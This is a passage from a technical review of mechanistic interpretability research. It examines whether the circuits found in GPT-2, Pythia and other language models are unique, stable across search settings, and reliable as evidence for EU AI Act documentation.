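A more basic gap is that two circuits can collide and both be wrong. The counting argument shows that their outputs are close to each other, but a faithful circuit's output has to be close to the full model's. Chen and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the full model prefers its answer by at least a margin γ on every prompt, and that pruning changes every logit by less than γ/2. The preferred answer then loses less than γ/2 and any rival gains less than γ/2, so the answer stays the same. That step is correct, but assuming such a small change amounts to assuming that the circuits are faithful. The theorem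 also assumes that two edge sets with low overlap and matching contributions exist. The counting argument is meant to prove that they exist, but it does so only under the conditions above.

The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful. In the three-edge chain, no single edge passes anything from input to output, but all three together give the correct answer on 86.7% of prompts. Edges that depend on one another like this have no fixed individual contributions to sum. The theorem makes it plausible that more than one circuit can pass a narrow test on few prompts, but the evidence that GPT-2 small has many IOI circuits comes from the searches.

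### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads for this task. These heads contribute little in an ordinary run but copy the right name to the output once the main name mover heads are disabled. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar response in language models, the hydra effect, in which one attention head or layer compensates when an experimenter ablates another.

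Backups can make the same component look vital for one task and unimportant for another. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) removed one first-layer head from GPT-2 small's circuits for continuing sequences. Performance fell by 91.9% for sequences of number words but by only 4.6% for numerals. The paper suggests that the model has "backup circuits or paths" for numerals that take over after damage.

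Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because the alternatives are active during normal operation, not only after damage, but their experiments don't establish this. To run circuit A alone, they set more than 96% of the network's edges to zero, which is far more damage than disabling a few name mover heads. Any component that becomes active after damage would be active in this test, and the search could include it in a circuit. To show that A and B both operate in the intact network, one would have to record the signals on their edges during an ordinary run, check that they match the signals when each circuit runs alone, and show that both sets contribute to the answer.

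## Seventy-five circuits for copying a word in Pythia models

Chen and colleagues found GPT-2 circuits with almost no common core, but these could still be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this possibility on 75 circuits for a copying task in Pythia models. They conclude that the circuits differ in structure but not in what they do. The evidence mostly supports this, although some of their tests are weaker than they look.

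### The task and the search

In the copying task, a language model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. It should continue with the target. A sequence might read:

river candle stone window basket **orange** table garden ticket winter pencil engine mirror butter forest silver river candle stone window basket

The correct next word is "orange". An answer counts as right only if the target gets the highest probability of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so guessing scores close to zero, compared with 50% on the two-name test.

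Earlier research found that models copy rare words less reliably than common ones, even though the copying rule is the same, so a model might have separate circuits for the two. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text and sorted the words into four frequency bands. Words in the lowest band occur roughly 1 to 4 times per million tokens, and words in the highest occur 54 to 186 times. All four bands have the same mix of word lengths. A control condition mixes words from all the bands, weighted by frequency.

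For each of these five conditions, they generated three data sets with newly drawn words and ran ACDC once on each. They did this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gives 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 circuits. The four larger models copy at least 92.9% of words correctly in every condition. The smallest copies only 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are less informative.

ACDC removes an edge e from the current circuit C if

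KL(M ‖ C without e) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ

where M is the full model and τ is the threshold. In the corrupted prompts, random words replace the second occurrence of the five words. (The published formula omits the subtraction. But the finished circuits have KL divergences of 0.21 to 0.71 and τ was never above 0.0016, so the program must have compared the increase with τ.) The researchers chose τ once for each model, on the control condition, so that differences between bands could not come from tuning. The circuits keep an average of 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest.

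### Differences between bands and between runs

The circuits for different bands share only some of their edges, but so do circuits for the same band:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 38.9% |
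| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 27.2% |

These overlaps are well above chance, which would be about 1.4% for two circuits of the usual size in the 1.4B model. Changing the band lowers the overlap by only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. That drop is statistically reliable in every model, but it is about as large as the ordinary variation between pairs of circuits. Two circuits for rare words differ nearly as much as one for rare words and one for common words. A researcher who extracted only one of each might see an overlap of 37% and mistake ordinary variation for evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

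Each repeated run used new words, so some of the variation within a band comes from the data. ACDC is also slightly unstable on identical data. On a second task, it found a circuit with 88 edges in one run and 99 in a repeat.

Edges found in only one condition are especially unstable. About 1% of them appear in all three runs for that condition, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges that all five conditions share.

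### Using a circuit on another band's words

If the circuits for rare and common words did different jobs, each should fail on the other's inputs. On average they lose very little:

| Model | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 41.7% | 39.4% |
| 160M | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| 410M | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| 1B | 93.1% | 90.2% |
| 1.4B | 87.9% | 85.6% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues make a stronger claim, about individual edges. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added a band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. They call the ratio transfer efficiency:

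transfer efficiency = (average gain on other conditions) / (gain on own condition)

It ranged from 81.4% in the 70M model to 97.0% in the 1.4B model. In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

They define a band's own edges as those found in no other condition, but the figures don't fit that definition. In all five models, the common edges plus the added ones score the same as the complete circuit, to within rounding, and the gains on other conditions also match those of complete circuits. They therefore seem to have added every edge in the circuit outside the common part, including those that two, three or four conditions share. The experiment shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, but not that the edges unique to a band do.

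Circuits also keep a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resample ablation, because it disappears when they set the removed edges to zero. But zero ablation pushed accuracy below 1% in the three largest models, so any advantage there would have been hard to detect. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points. It was not statistically significant, but word frequency may still have a small effect.

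The clearest exception to equal performance is in the 1.4B model. Its circuits for the two more frequent bands score 71.7% on words from the two rarer bands, where circuits extracted for those words score about 83%. The circuits for rarer words show no such loss on frequent words. They are also larger, with 2,567 edges in the lowest-frequency band compared with 2,024 in the highest, and the researchers think this explains the asymmetry. They are probably right, but it means the smaller circuits leave out something that helps with rare words.

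Circuits with equal accuracy can also fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, two circuits are both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their high accuracy would produce much of this agreement by chance. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree 79% of the time if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right 96.4% of the time would agree 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. The full models seldom make mistakes on this task, so most of the circuits' errors are departures from the full model caused by pruning.

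### The shared core

The edges found in all five conditions, called the strict core, recover 71% of the complete circuit's accuracy on their own in the 70M model, but this falls to 67%, 53%, 45% and 14% as the models get larger. A majority core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. In the 1.4B model it scores about 92%, while a single circuit averages 88%.

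The strict core contains a mechanism known from earlier work. Previous-token heads record, at each position, which word came just before. Induction heads use this record to find where the current word occurred earlier and copy the word that followed it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern are in the strict core.

A variation on the task suggests that this is the only method available. Bayat Makou and colleagues placed the target before the five words instead of after them, so that the model would have to copy backwards. Pythia-160M never gave the right answer, and in 94.2% of cases it gave the word that had followed the five words.

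The two cores suggest that part of a circuit may be fixed and the rest partly arbitrary. If copying, like the behaviour in the earlier example, needed component a and either b or c, some runs would return {a, b} and others {a, c}. The strict core, {a}, would fail, but a majority vote would work because it would keep a and whichever of b and c came up more often.

The same pattern could arise even if no edges substitute for one another. ACDC removes any edge whose removal worsens its metric by less than τ, so each run may discard a few slightly useful edges. A single circuit would lose little accuracy, but the strict core would lack every edge that any of the five runs discarded. The majority core would still contain most of them. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether, in a circuit that lacks a majority edge, another edge performs that edge's function.

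Under either explanation, a researcher can be much more confident about the induction heads than about an edge that appeared in one run. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them.

### Keeping components or keeping edges

The strict core looks far better if the test keeps whole components. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges and replaces the signals on all the others. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

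The difference can be large because components have many outgoing edges. An attention head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4B feeds 392 later inputs. If the circuit includes one of those edges, a source-level test restores the other 391 as well. The strict core's accuracy under the two tests was:

| Model | Edge-level | Source-level | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 |
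| 160M | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 |
| 410M | 51.4% | 98.9% | 48 |
| 1B | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 |
| 1.4B | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 |

At source level, the strict core appears to explain the behavior almost completely in the four larger models, and the differences between circuits seem not to matter. The edge-level test shows, however, that in the 1.4B model most of this performance depends on connections that the search selected in only some conditions or in none.

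The source-level result still shows that the components in the strict core are nearly sufficient when all their outgoing connections work. A claim about which components do the copying may therefore be more stable than a claim about which edges do. But a high source-level score doesn't support a diagram of specific edges.

### Swapping internal states between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether rare and common words have interchangeable internal states. They ran the model on two prompts, copied the residual stream at the final position from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. Models with at least 160M parameters did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of frequency bands. Success rates for swaps within a band and swaps between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

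This is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which in the 70M, 160M and 410M models was the last layer. The model computes its next word from the residual stream at that point, so copying the whole stream necessarily copies the answer. The success rate at that layer only measures how often the model answered the first prompt correctly.

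In the 1B and 1.4B models, two layers remained after the swap, so the result was not guaranteed. It shows that these last layers can read the answer whichever band it comes from, but not that the earlier layers computed it in the same way. The swaps also took place in the full model, so they don't compare the extracted circuits with one another. The main evidence for functional similarity is therefore the tests of the circuits on other bands.

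### A control with two known rules

As a control, the researchers tested whether their method for finding similar function could also detect a difference when one exists. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the last token and copies the token after it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table it memorised during training.

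Seven of the ten transformers learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers broke the copying rule and left the memorised rule almost intact, while disabling the MLP blocks there did the reverse. The researchers ran the same circuit search on these six.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1%, compared with about 14.1% expected from their sizes alone. When the test compared only the two rules' answers, a circuit for one rule scored 57.7% on the other, little better than guessing. Average transfer efficiency was −5.6%, meaning the edges for one rule slightly hurt performance on the other.

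The search can therefore detect two mechanisms in the easy case where one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The researchers left out the seventh transformer because its memorised rule also used attention. A language model with two similar copying mechanisms would probably be closer to that excluded case, and the control doesn't show that the search would detect both mechanisms there.

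### Subject-verb agreement

Copying random words is an unusual task, so Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement. A typical prompt is "The curtains near the scaffold", and the model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is". They again varied how common the nouns were, but could match only three frequency bands for word length.

Most of the pattern held. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. On average, the majority core had 99.6% to 103.8% of the complete circuits' accuracy. Circuits did 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, but the difference was statistically significant only for the 410M model.

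On this task, circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred less well than circuits for common nouns. This supports the view that circuits for rarer nouns transferred better in copying because they were larger. The replication did not include state swaps or the source-level comparison.

### Limits of the comparison

Three runs per condition allow only a rough comparison of the circuits' structure. In the 1B model, the study had a 69% chance of detecting a difference in overlap as large as the one it found. The researchers recommend at least five runs for models that size or larger, but the 75 copying circuits alone took about 736 hours of GPU time.

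ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, a practice that *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* criticises in existing methods. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, the edge would still count as shared, and a circuit would transfer between bands more easily than it should. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated each shared edge's effect at each position and found slight but statistically clear differences between bands. They did not search for separate circuits at each position.

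They also did not look inside components. Two circuits that share an attention head could send different signals through it, as in the prompt-specific circuits of Franco and colleagues, and comparing edges would not detect this.

### Sampling from an equivalence class

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC samples from an equivalence class of valid circuits. On this reading, many edges are individually dispensable, and small differences in the data determine which survive pruning. They checked this by ranking edges independently of ACDC, using edge attribution patching that averages gradients. Edges found in only one condition mostly ranked below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, while the strict core ranked well above it. A slightly different data set would be expected to change such marginal edges.

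This explains the variation between runs well, but the circuits in the class are less alike than the term suggests. In the exact networks, circuits in one class gave identical outputs. The Pythia circuits have similar accuracy, but they make different errors and their output probabilities differ noticeably from the full model's, so they count as equivalent only if those differences are acceptable.

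The study varied the data but not the order in which ACDC tests edges, so its runs may have covered only a small part of the class. Testing edges in other orders could shrink the strict core further. The researchers say their results do not show whether the model has several independent pathways or one pathway that several sets of edges can represent.

The agreement between circuits also comes mainly from one search method with fixed settings for each model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the settings on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and concluded that circuit-level evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis.

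## One behaviour analysed with 15,840 combinations of settings

Anyone looking for a circuit has to choose a search method, a way of disabling the rest of the network, a score and a cut-off. Earlier work had shown that changing even one such setting can matter a great deal. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale varied seven settings at once and compared the conclusions an analyst would have drawn.

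### One circuit with many scores

Wang and colleagues got their faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of whole components with their averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses those components. In 2024, Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other ways. When they disabled edges instead of components, which suits a circuit defined by its edges, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they disabled parts of the network at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

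A circuit's score also depends on whether its results are averaged across prompts before or after they are divided by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and a circuit does so by 3 and by 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.7/2.05, or 83%. Dividing first gives 75% and 400%, which average to 238%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, and they took the spread as a sign that the circuit fails on many individual prompts.

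Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of the extreme scores harmless. They compared circuits with the full model both with and without dividing by the change in the full model's preference between the normal and the corrupted input. The worst scores came mainly from prompts where this change was close to zero, and the undivided gap between circuit and model on those prompts tended to be small. This explains the outliers, but not why the median score changes with the ablation method.

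That change can have a good reason, as in a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied. A compiler had produced its weights from a program, so the researchers knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a string, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation erases the information, so the circuit does need the edge. Both circuits are correct, but for different questions, because only the circuit with the edge includes working out the position as part of the task.

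### Instability in the scores themselves

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who had helped count circuits in XOR networks, later measured how much circuits in language models change when the data or settings do (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025). They first measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by ablating it on every input. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

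They then extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. They made 100 data sets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats (bootstrap resampling), and ran the search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts. The table shows circuit error, the share of the circuit's answers that differ from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Error | Overlap, new prompts | Error |
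|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Later year, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Verb agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

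The average overlap was 0.561 for resampled prompts, 0.790 for new ones and 0.799 for paraphrased ones. The perfect score for verb agreement in GPT-2 small means little, because that circuit was a single edge under almost every setting.

Many of the Llama circuits barely reproduce the model's behaviour. If two circuits differ but each fails on two thirds of the prompts, the difference shows that the search is unreliable, but it does not show that the model contains two explanations. The rows for choosing a later year are stronger evidence, because those circuits match the model on about four fifths of inputs and still share well under half their edges.

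Changing the settings had a larger effect. In Llama-Instruct, two sets of options for the later-year task gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. For IOI, circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge, and both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in models with one to two billion parameters and proposes counting how often each edge appears in the circuit across settings.

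Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because better estimates might remove some of it. Wu and colleagues removed some. The usual method, which averages gradients over several steps, multiplies the average by the total change in the signal. Their method weights each gradient by the change in that step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) · (signal at step k+1 − signal at step k)

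Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and then stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 4. The usual method gives 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2, while the new method gives 4. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the usual method's, at similar faithfulness.

### The grid of settings

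Mahale studied GPT-2 small on IOI, took every option from a published implementation, and registered the plan before the main run. The grid had seven search objectives, 22 pairings of an ablation method with a type of corrupted prompt, two prompt variants, five samples of prompts, four evaluation metrics and three thresholds:

7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480

One search objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which Miller and colleagues had released. That left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 analyses were usable and produced 3,218 different circuits. All the searches score edges by gradients, so the grid doesn't cover ACDC or learned masks.

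A fixed piece of code then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might put in its technical documentation. The main version gives the layers where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements occurred.

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements:

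F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that led to a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. If three analyses out of four point to early layers and one to late layers, F = 1 − (3 · 2 + 1 · 0)/(4 · 3) = 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs disagree. With nine statements, F can't go much above 89%.

### What the EU rules ask for

Mahale chose this output because the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, this documentation must give authorities the information they need to judge whether a system complies. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

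Neither passage mentions circuits or layers. The first is in a list of design specifications, alongside design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A company could probably meet it without examining the network's internals. Mahale also wrote a version of the statement for people affected by a decision, based on Article 86. That article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A statement that GPT-2 picks names in its early layers would be of little use to such a person.

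So the law doesn't require anyone to file circuit evidence, and the study measures how reliable that evidence would be if someone did. Someone might, since Glassbox, an open-source toolkit, uses circuit analyses to help draft Annex IV documentation. Its introductory example is an IOI sentence in GPT-2. There is also time to improve the evidence. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gives companies longer to meet the high-risk requirements, the first of which now apply from December 2027.

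### Early layers or late layers

The flip rate was 73.2%, above the 20% limit that Mahale had set in advance. The most common conclusion, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. These two accounts of where one model performs one task contradict each other.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, mostly because the circuits differ so much in size, so the low figure is not strong evidence that they are unrelated. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a ten-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1%. Given the published number of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained.

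Circuit size also accounts for much of the contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 analyses with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. Given the counts, it must be the one describing a distributed circuit in early layers, and these analyses make up 87% of those behind it. Random selections of 1,000 or more edges also led to a single statement every time, because they touch all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. For the largest circuits, the code may therefore return "early layers" for any nearly complete network, whatever the task.

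Mahale tried fixing each setting in turn, comparing only analyses that shared it:

| Setting held fixed | Options in the final grid | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

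Holding the ablation method fixed reduces the disagreement by only three percentage points, so most of it does not come from analysts asking different questions, unlike the disagreement between the two circuits in the compiled transformer. The small change in the last row means that analysts who used the same prompts would still disagree about everything else, not that the choice of prompts is harmless.

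Fixing the size of the circuit lowers the flip rate far more than fixing any setting. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the statement to early, middle or late layers, the rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit. That figure averages the largest circuits, which never disagree, with smaller ones, which often do. With the full statement, the rate at equal size is 27.5%, but leaving out the two largest sizes raises it to 45%.

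### Comparison with random circuits

A flip rate needs a baseline, since random edges would also produce statements. At equal size, the real circuits had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random ones. Over the whole grid the order reverses, and random circuits with the same mix of sizes had a lower flip rate than the real ones, at 67.7%. Mahale warns against concluding from this that the real searches are less consistent than chance, because large random circuits all produce the same statement, which makes the random set look stable.

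| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

At the smaller sizes, the searches agree more often than random choices would, so they are clearly finding something about the model. But two analysts with ten-edge circuits would still make different statements almost half the time.

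### Cohen's kappa and interchangeable circuits

Mahale tested whether the circuits all belong to one equivalence class, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggested of theirs, by checking whether they get the same prompts right. If they do belong to one class, the flip rate arguably doesn't matter, because it only reflects which member of the class an analyst happened to draw. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts.

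Cohen's kappa takes out the part of that agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on half the prompts and agree on 50% of them, their kappa is 0. Kappa over the whole grid was 0.015, so knowing where one circuit fails barely helps predict where another does. Mahale concludes that the circuits can't be interchangeable.

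The conclusion is right for the set as a whole, but many circuits in the set hardly work, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues were describing circuits that can do the task. In the grid, 3,947 of the 7,561 analyses, or 52%, entered the set through a metric called comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. A set of edges can score well on this metric without being able to do the task alone. For example, removing the first and last edges of Chen and colleagues' three-edge chain ruined the model's performance, but without the middle edge those two carry nothing from input to output.

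The comprehensiveness threshold excluded only 13 of 3,960 combinations. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does by itself, excluded 3,083 of 3,960.

A third of the surviving analyses have just ten edges, and accuracy at the low end of the range is about 51%. If a right answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, as is usual for IOI, guessing would score about the same. Two series of coin tosses would also have a kappa near zero, even though they don't use different mechanisms. For circuits with near-chance accuracy, a low kappa shows that they fail to explain the behaviour, which a sufficiency test would have shown directly.

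Mahale reports that kappa stays between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reaches 95%. This is better evidence, since circuits that accurate would pass many sufficiency tests. But at that accuracy, kappa depends on the few prompts the circuits miss, and pruning damage alone may cause those misses. The copying circuits in Pythia also had low kappas, although they worked on one another's inputs. A near-zero kappa at high accuracy shows that two circuits don't behave identically, but they may still reach their many shared right answers in the same way.

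### Circuits that pass a sufficiency test

We can learn very little from the headline figures about circuits that can do the task alone. Even the flip rate of 59.4% with the metric fixed mostly reflects comprehensiveness, because it weights every pair of analyses equally. Of the pairs that share a metric, 77% share comprehensiveness and only 4% share sufficiency. If the 877 analyses that passed on sufficiency had all led to the same statement, or to nine different ones, the flip rate would have changed by a few points at most.

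The largest circuits probably pass most often, since accuracy rises with size, and they never lead to conflicting statements. This agreement means little, because a circuit of 10,000 edges contains 31% of the network, and a random selection may lead to the same statement.

Circuits of 1,000 and 2,000 edges leave out more than 90% of the network. When circuits of equal size were compared, their statements still differed in 51% of pairs at 1,000 edges and 57% at 2,000, while those of random circuits never differed at either size. If these circuits are accurate, an analyst who tests for sufficiency could still place the behaviour in the wrong layers, or in layers that a colleague's equally good circuit hardly uses. Recomputing the flip rate for accurate circuits alone, one size at a time, would settle whether they also disagree, without new searches.

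Chen and colleagues found nearly separate IOI circuits that get every prompt right, so circuits in this model can pass a sufficiency test and still differ in their edges. It is less clear whether they can also differ in which layers they use. Mahale has registered a repeat of the study on Pythia-160M but had not run it as of August 2026.

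## Every subset of twelve neurons, and circuits that change between inputs

A group of twelve neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this for groups in three pretrained models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

The study follows up a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. A much larger model, Qwen3-32B, answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The 18 neurons Goodfire chose therefore matter as a group, but the demonstration doesn't show how many of them had to be removed to change the answer, or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

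### The Lion King question

Yavuz's version of the riddle asks, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and kept, for each model, those it answered correctly with a large enough margin:

m = logit of "Scar" − logit of "Simba"

To push the model towards the intermediate answer, Yavuz first ran it on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and recorded its neurons' activations at the last token. Copying (patching) some of these activations into the same neurons during the two-step question lowers the margin. The answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

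Yavuz chose twelve neurons for each question. Yavuz first used a gradient estimate to pick 300 candidates, then patched each one alone. The twelve are the six with the strongest measured effects and the next six by gradient estimate. Patching twelve random neurons never flipped an answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
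| Smallest flipping subset, Lion King | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median question | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Two subsets are disjoint if they have no neuron in common. In Llama and Gemma, every subset that flips the answer to the Lion King question has at least seven of the twelve neurons, so no two of them can be disjoint. In Qwen, Yavuz patched four different four-neuron subsets and let the model write out its answer for each. It wrote "Simba" every time, but all four subsets contain the same two neurons. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets in the table from logits alone, without checking what the model would write.

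Some flips are milder than the change from Scar to Simba. When Qwen was asked which country contains the city where the Beatles formed, its answer changed from "England" to "Liverpool, England", which is still right.

Since the search covered only twelve neurons per question, a question without disjoint subsets among them may have some elsewhere in the model.

### Why the margin matters

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Across the three models, they existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results and calls the finding exploratory. The cases aren't independent, because many questions appear in more than one model. On the questions all three models share, Qwen had the largest margins and the fewest disjoint subsets, so some other difference between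 the models could be responsible.

However, simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect such a link. Suppose that patching any of the twelve neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and that these effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two disjoint sets of five can each flip it. If the margin is 4, each neuron has the same effect but a flip takes nine of them, and any two sets of nine out of twelve share at least six. When effects add up, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if their combined effect is more than twice the margin.

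The real effects were close enough to additive for this reasoning to apply roughly. In a typical question, the scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. A confident answer may therefore seem to depend on one particular set of neurons only because overturning it takes most of the group. Counting the subsets that reach a fixed share of the whole group's effect, such as 30%, would remove the margin's direct influence.

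### Changing an answer and reproducing one

Yavuz's test overwrites a subset and leaves everything else running, which is roughly the reverse of a faithfulness test. A flipping subset is therefore more like a blocking set, whose removal stops the behaviour, than a circuit that can produce the behaviour.

Two disjoint flipping subsets don't imply two circuits. If component a feeds b, and b feeds the output, overwriting either one can change the answer, but the network has only one pathway. In the two-pathway OR network, by contrast, setting just one node to zero changes nothing. Disjoint flipping subsets may mean that a behaviour is easy to break in several places, not that the network has spare pathways.

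Patching both disrupts the model's computation and brings in activations from a question whose answer is "Simba". Over all the questions and models, it raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's logit by 3.7. But when Yavuz copied in activations from a different two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect is therefore disruption that doesn't depend on supplying the right intermediate answer.

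### A signal that is the same for every question

In Yavuz's other experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected twelve neurons and set them to zero, which cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The twelve neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

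The model depends on these neurons, but that doesn't show that they store knowledge about capitals. When Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same whether the right answer was Paris or Stockholm, typically varying by about 0.12 around a size of 2.53.

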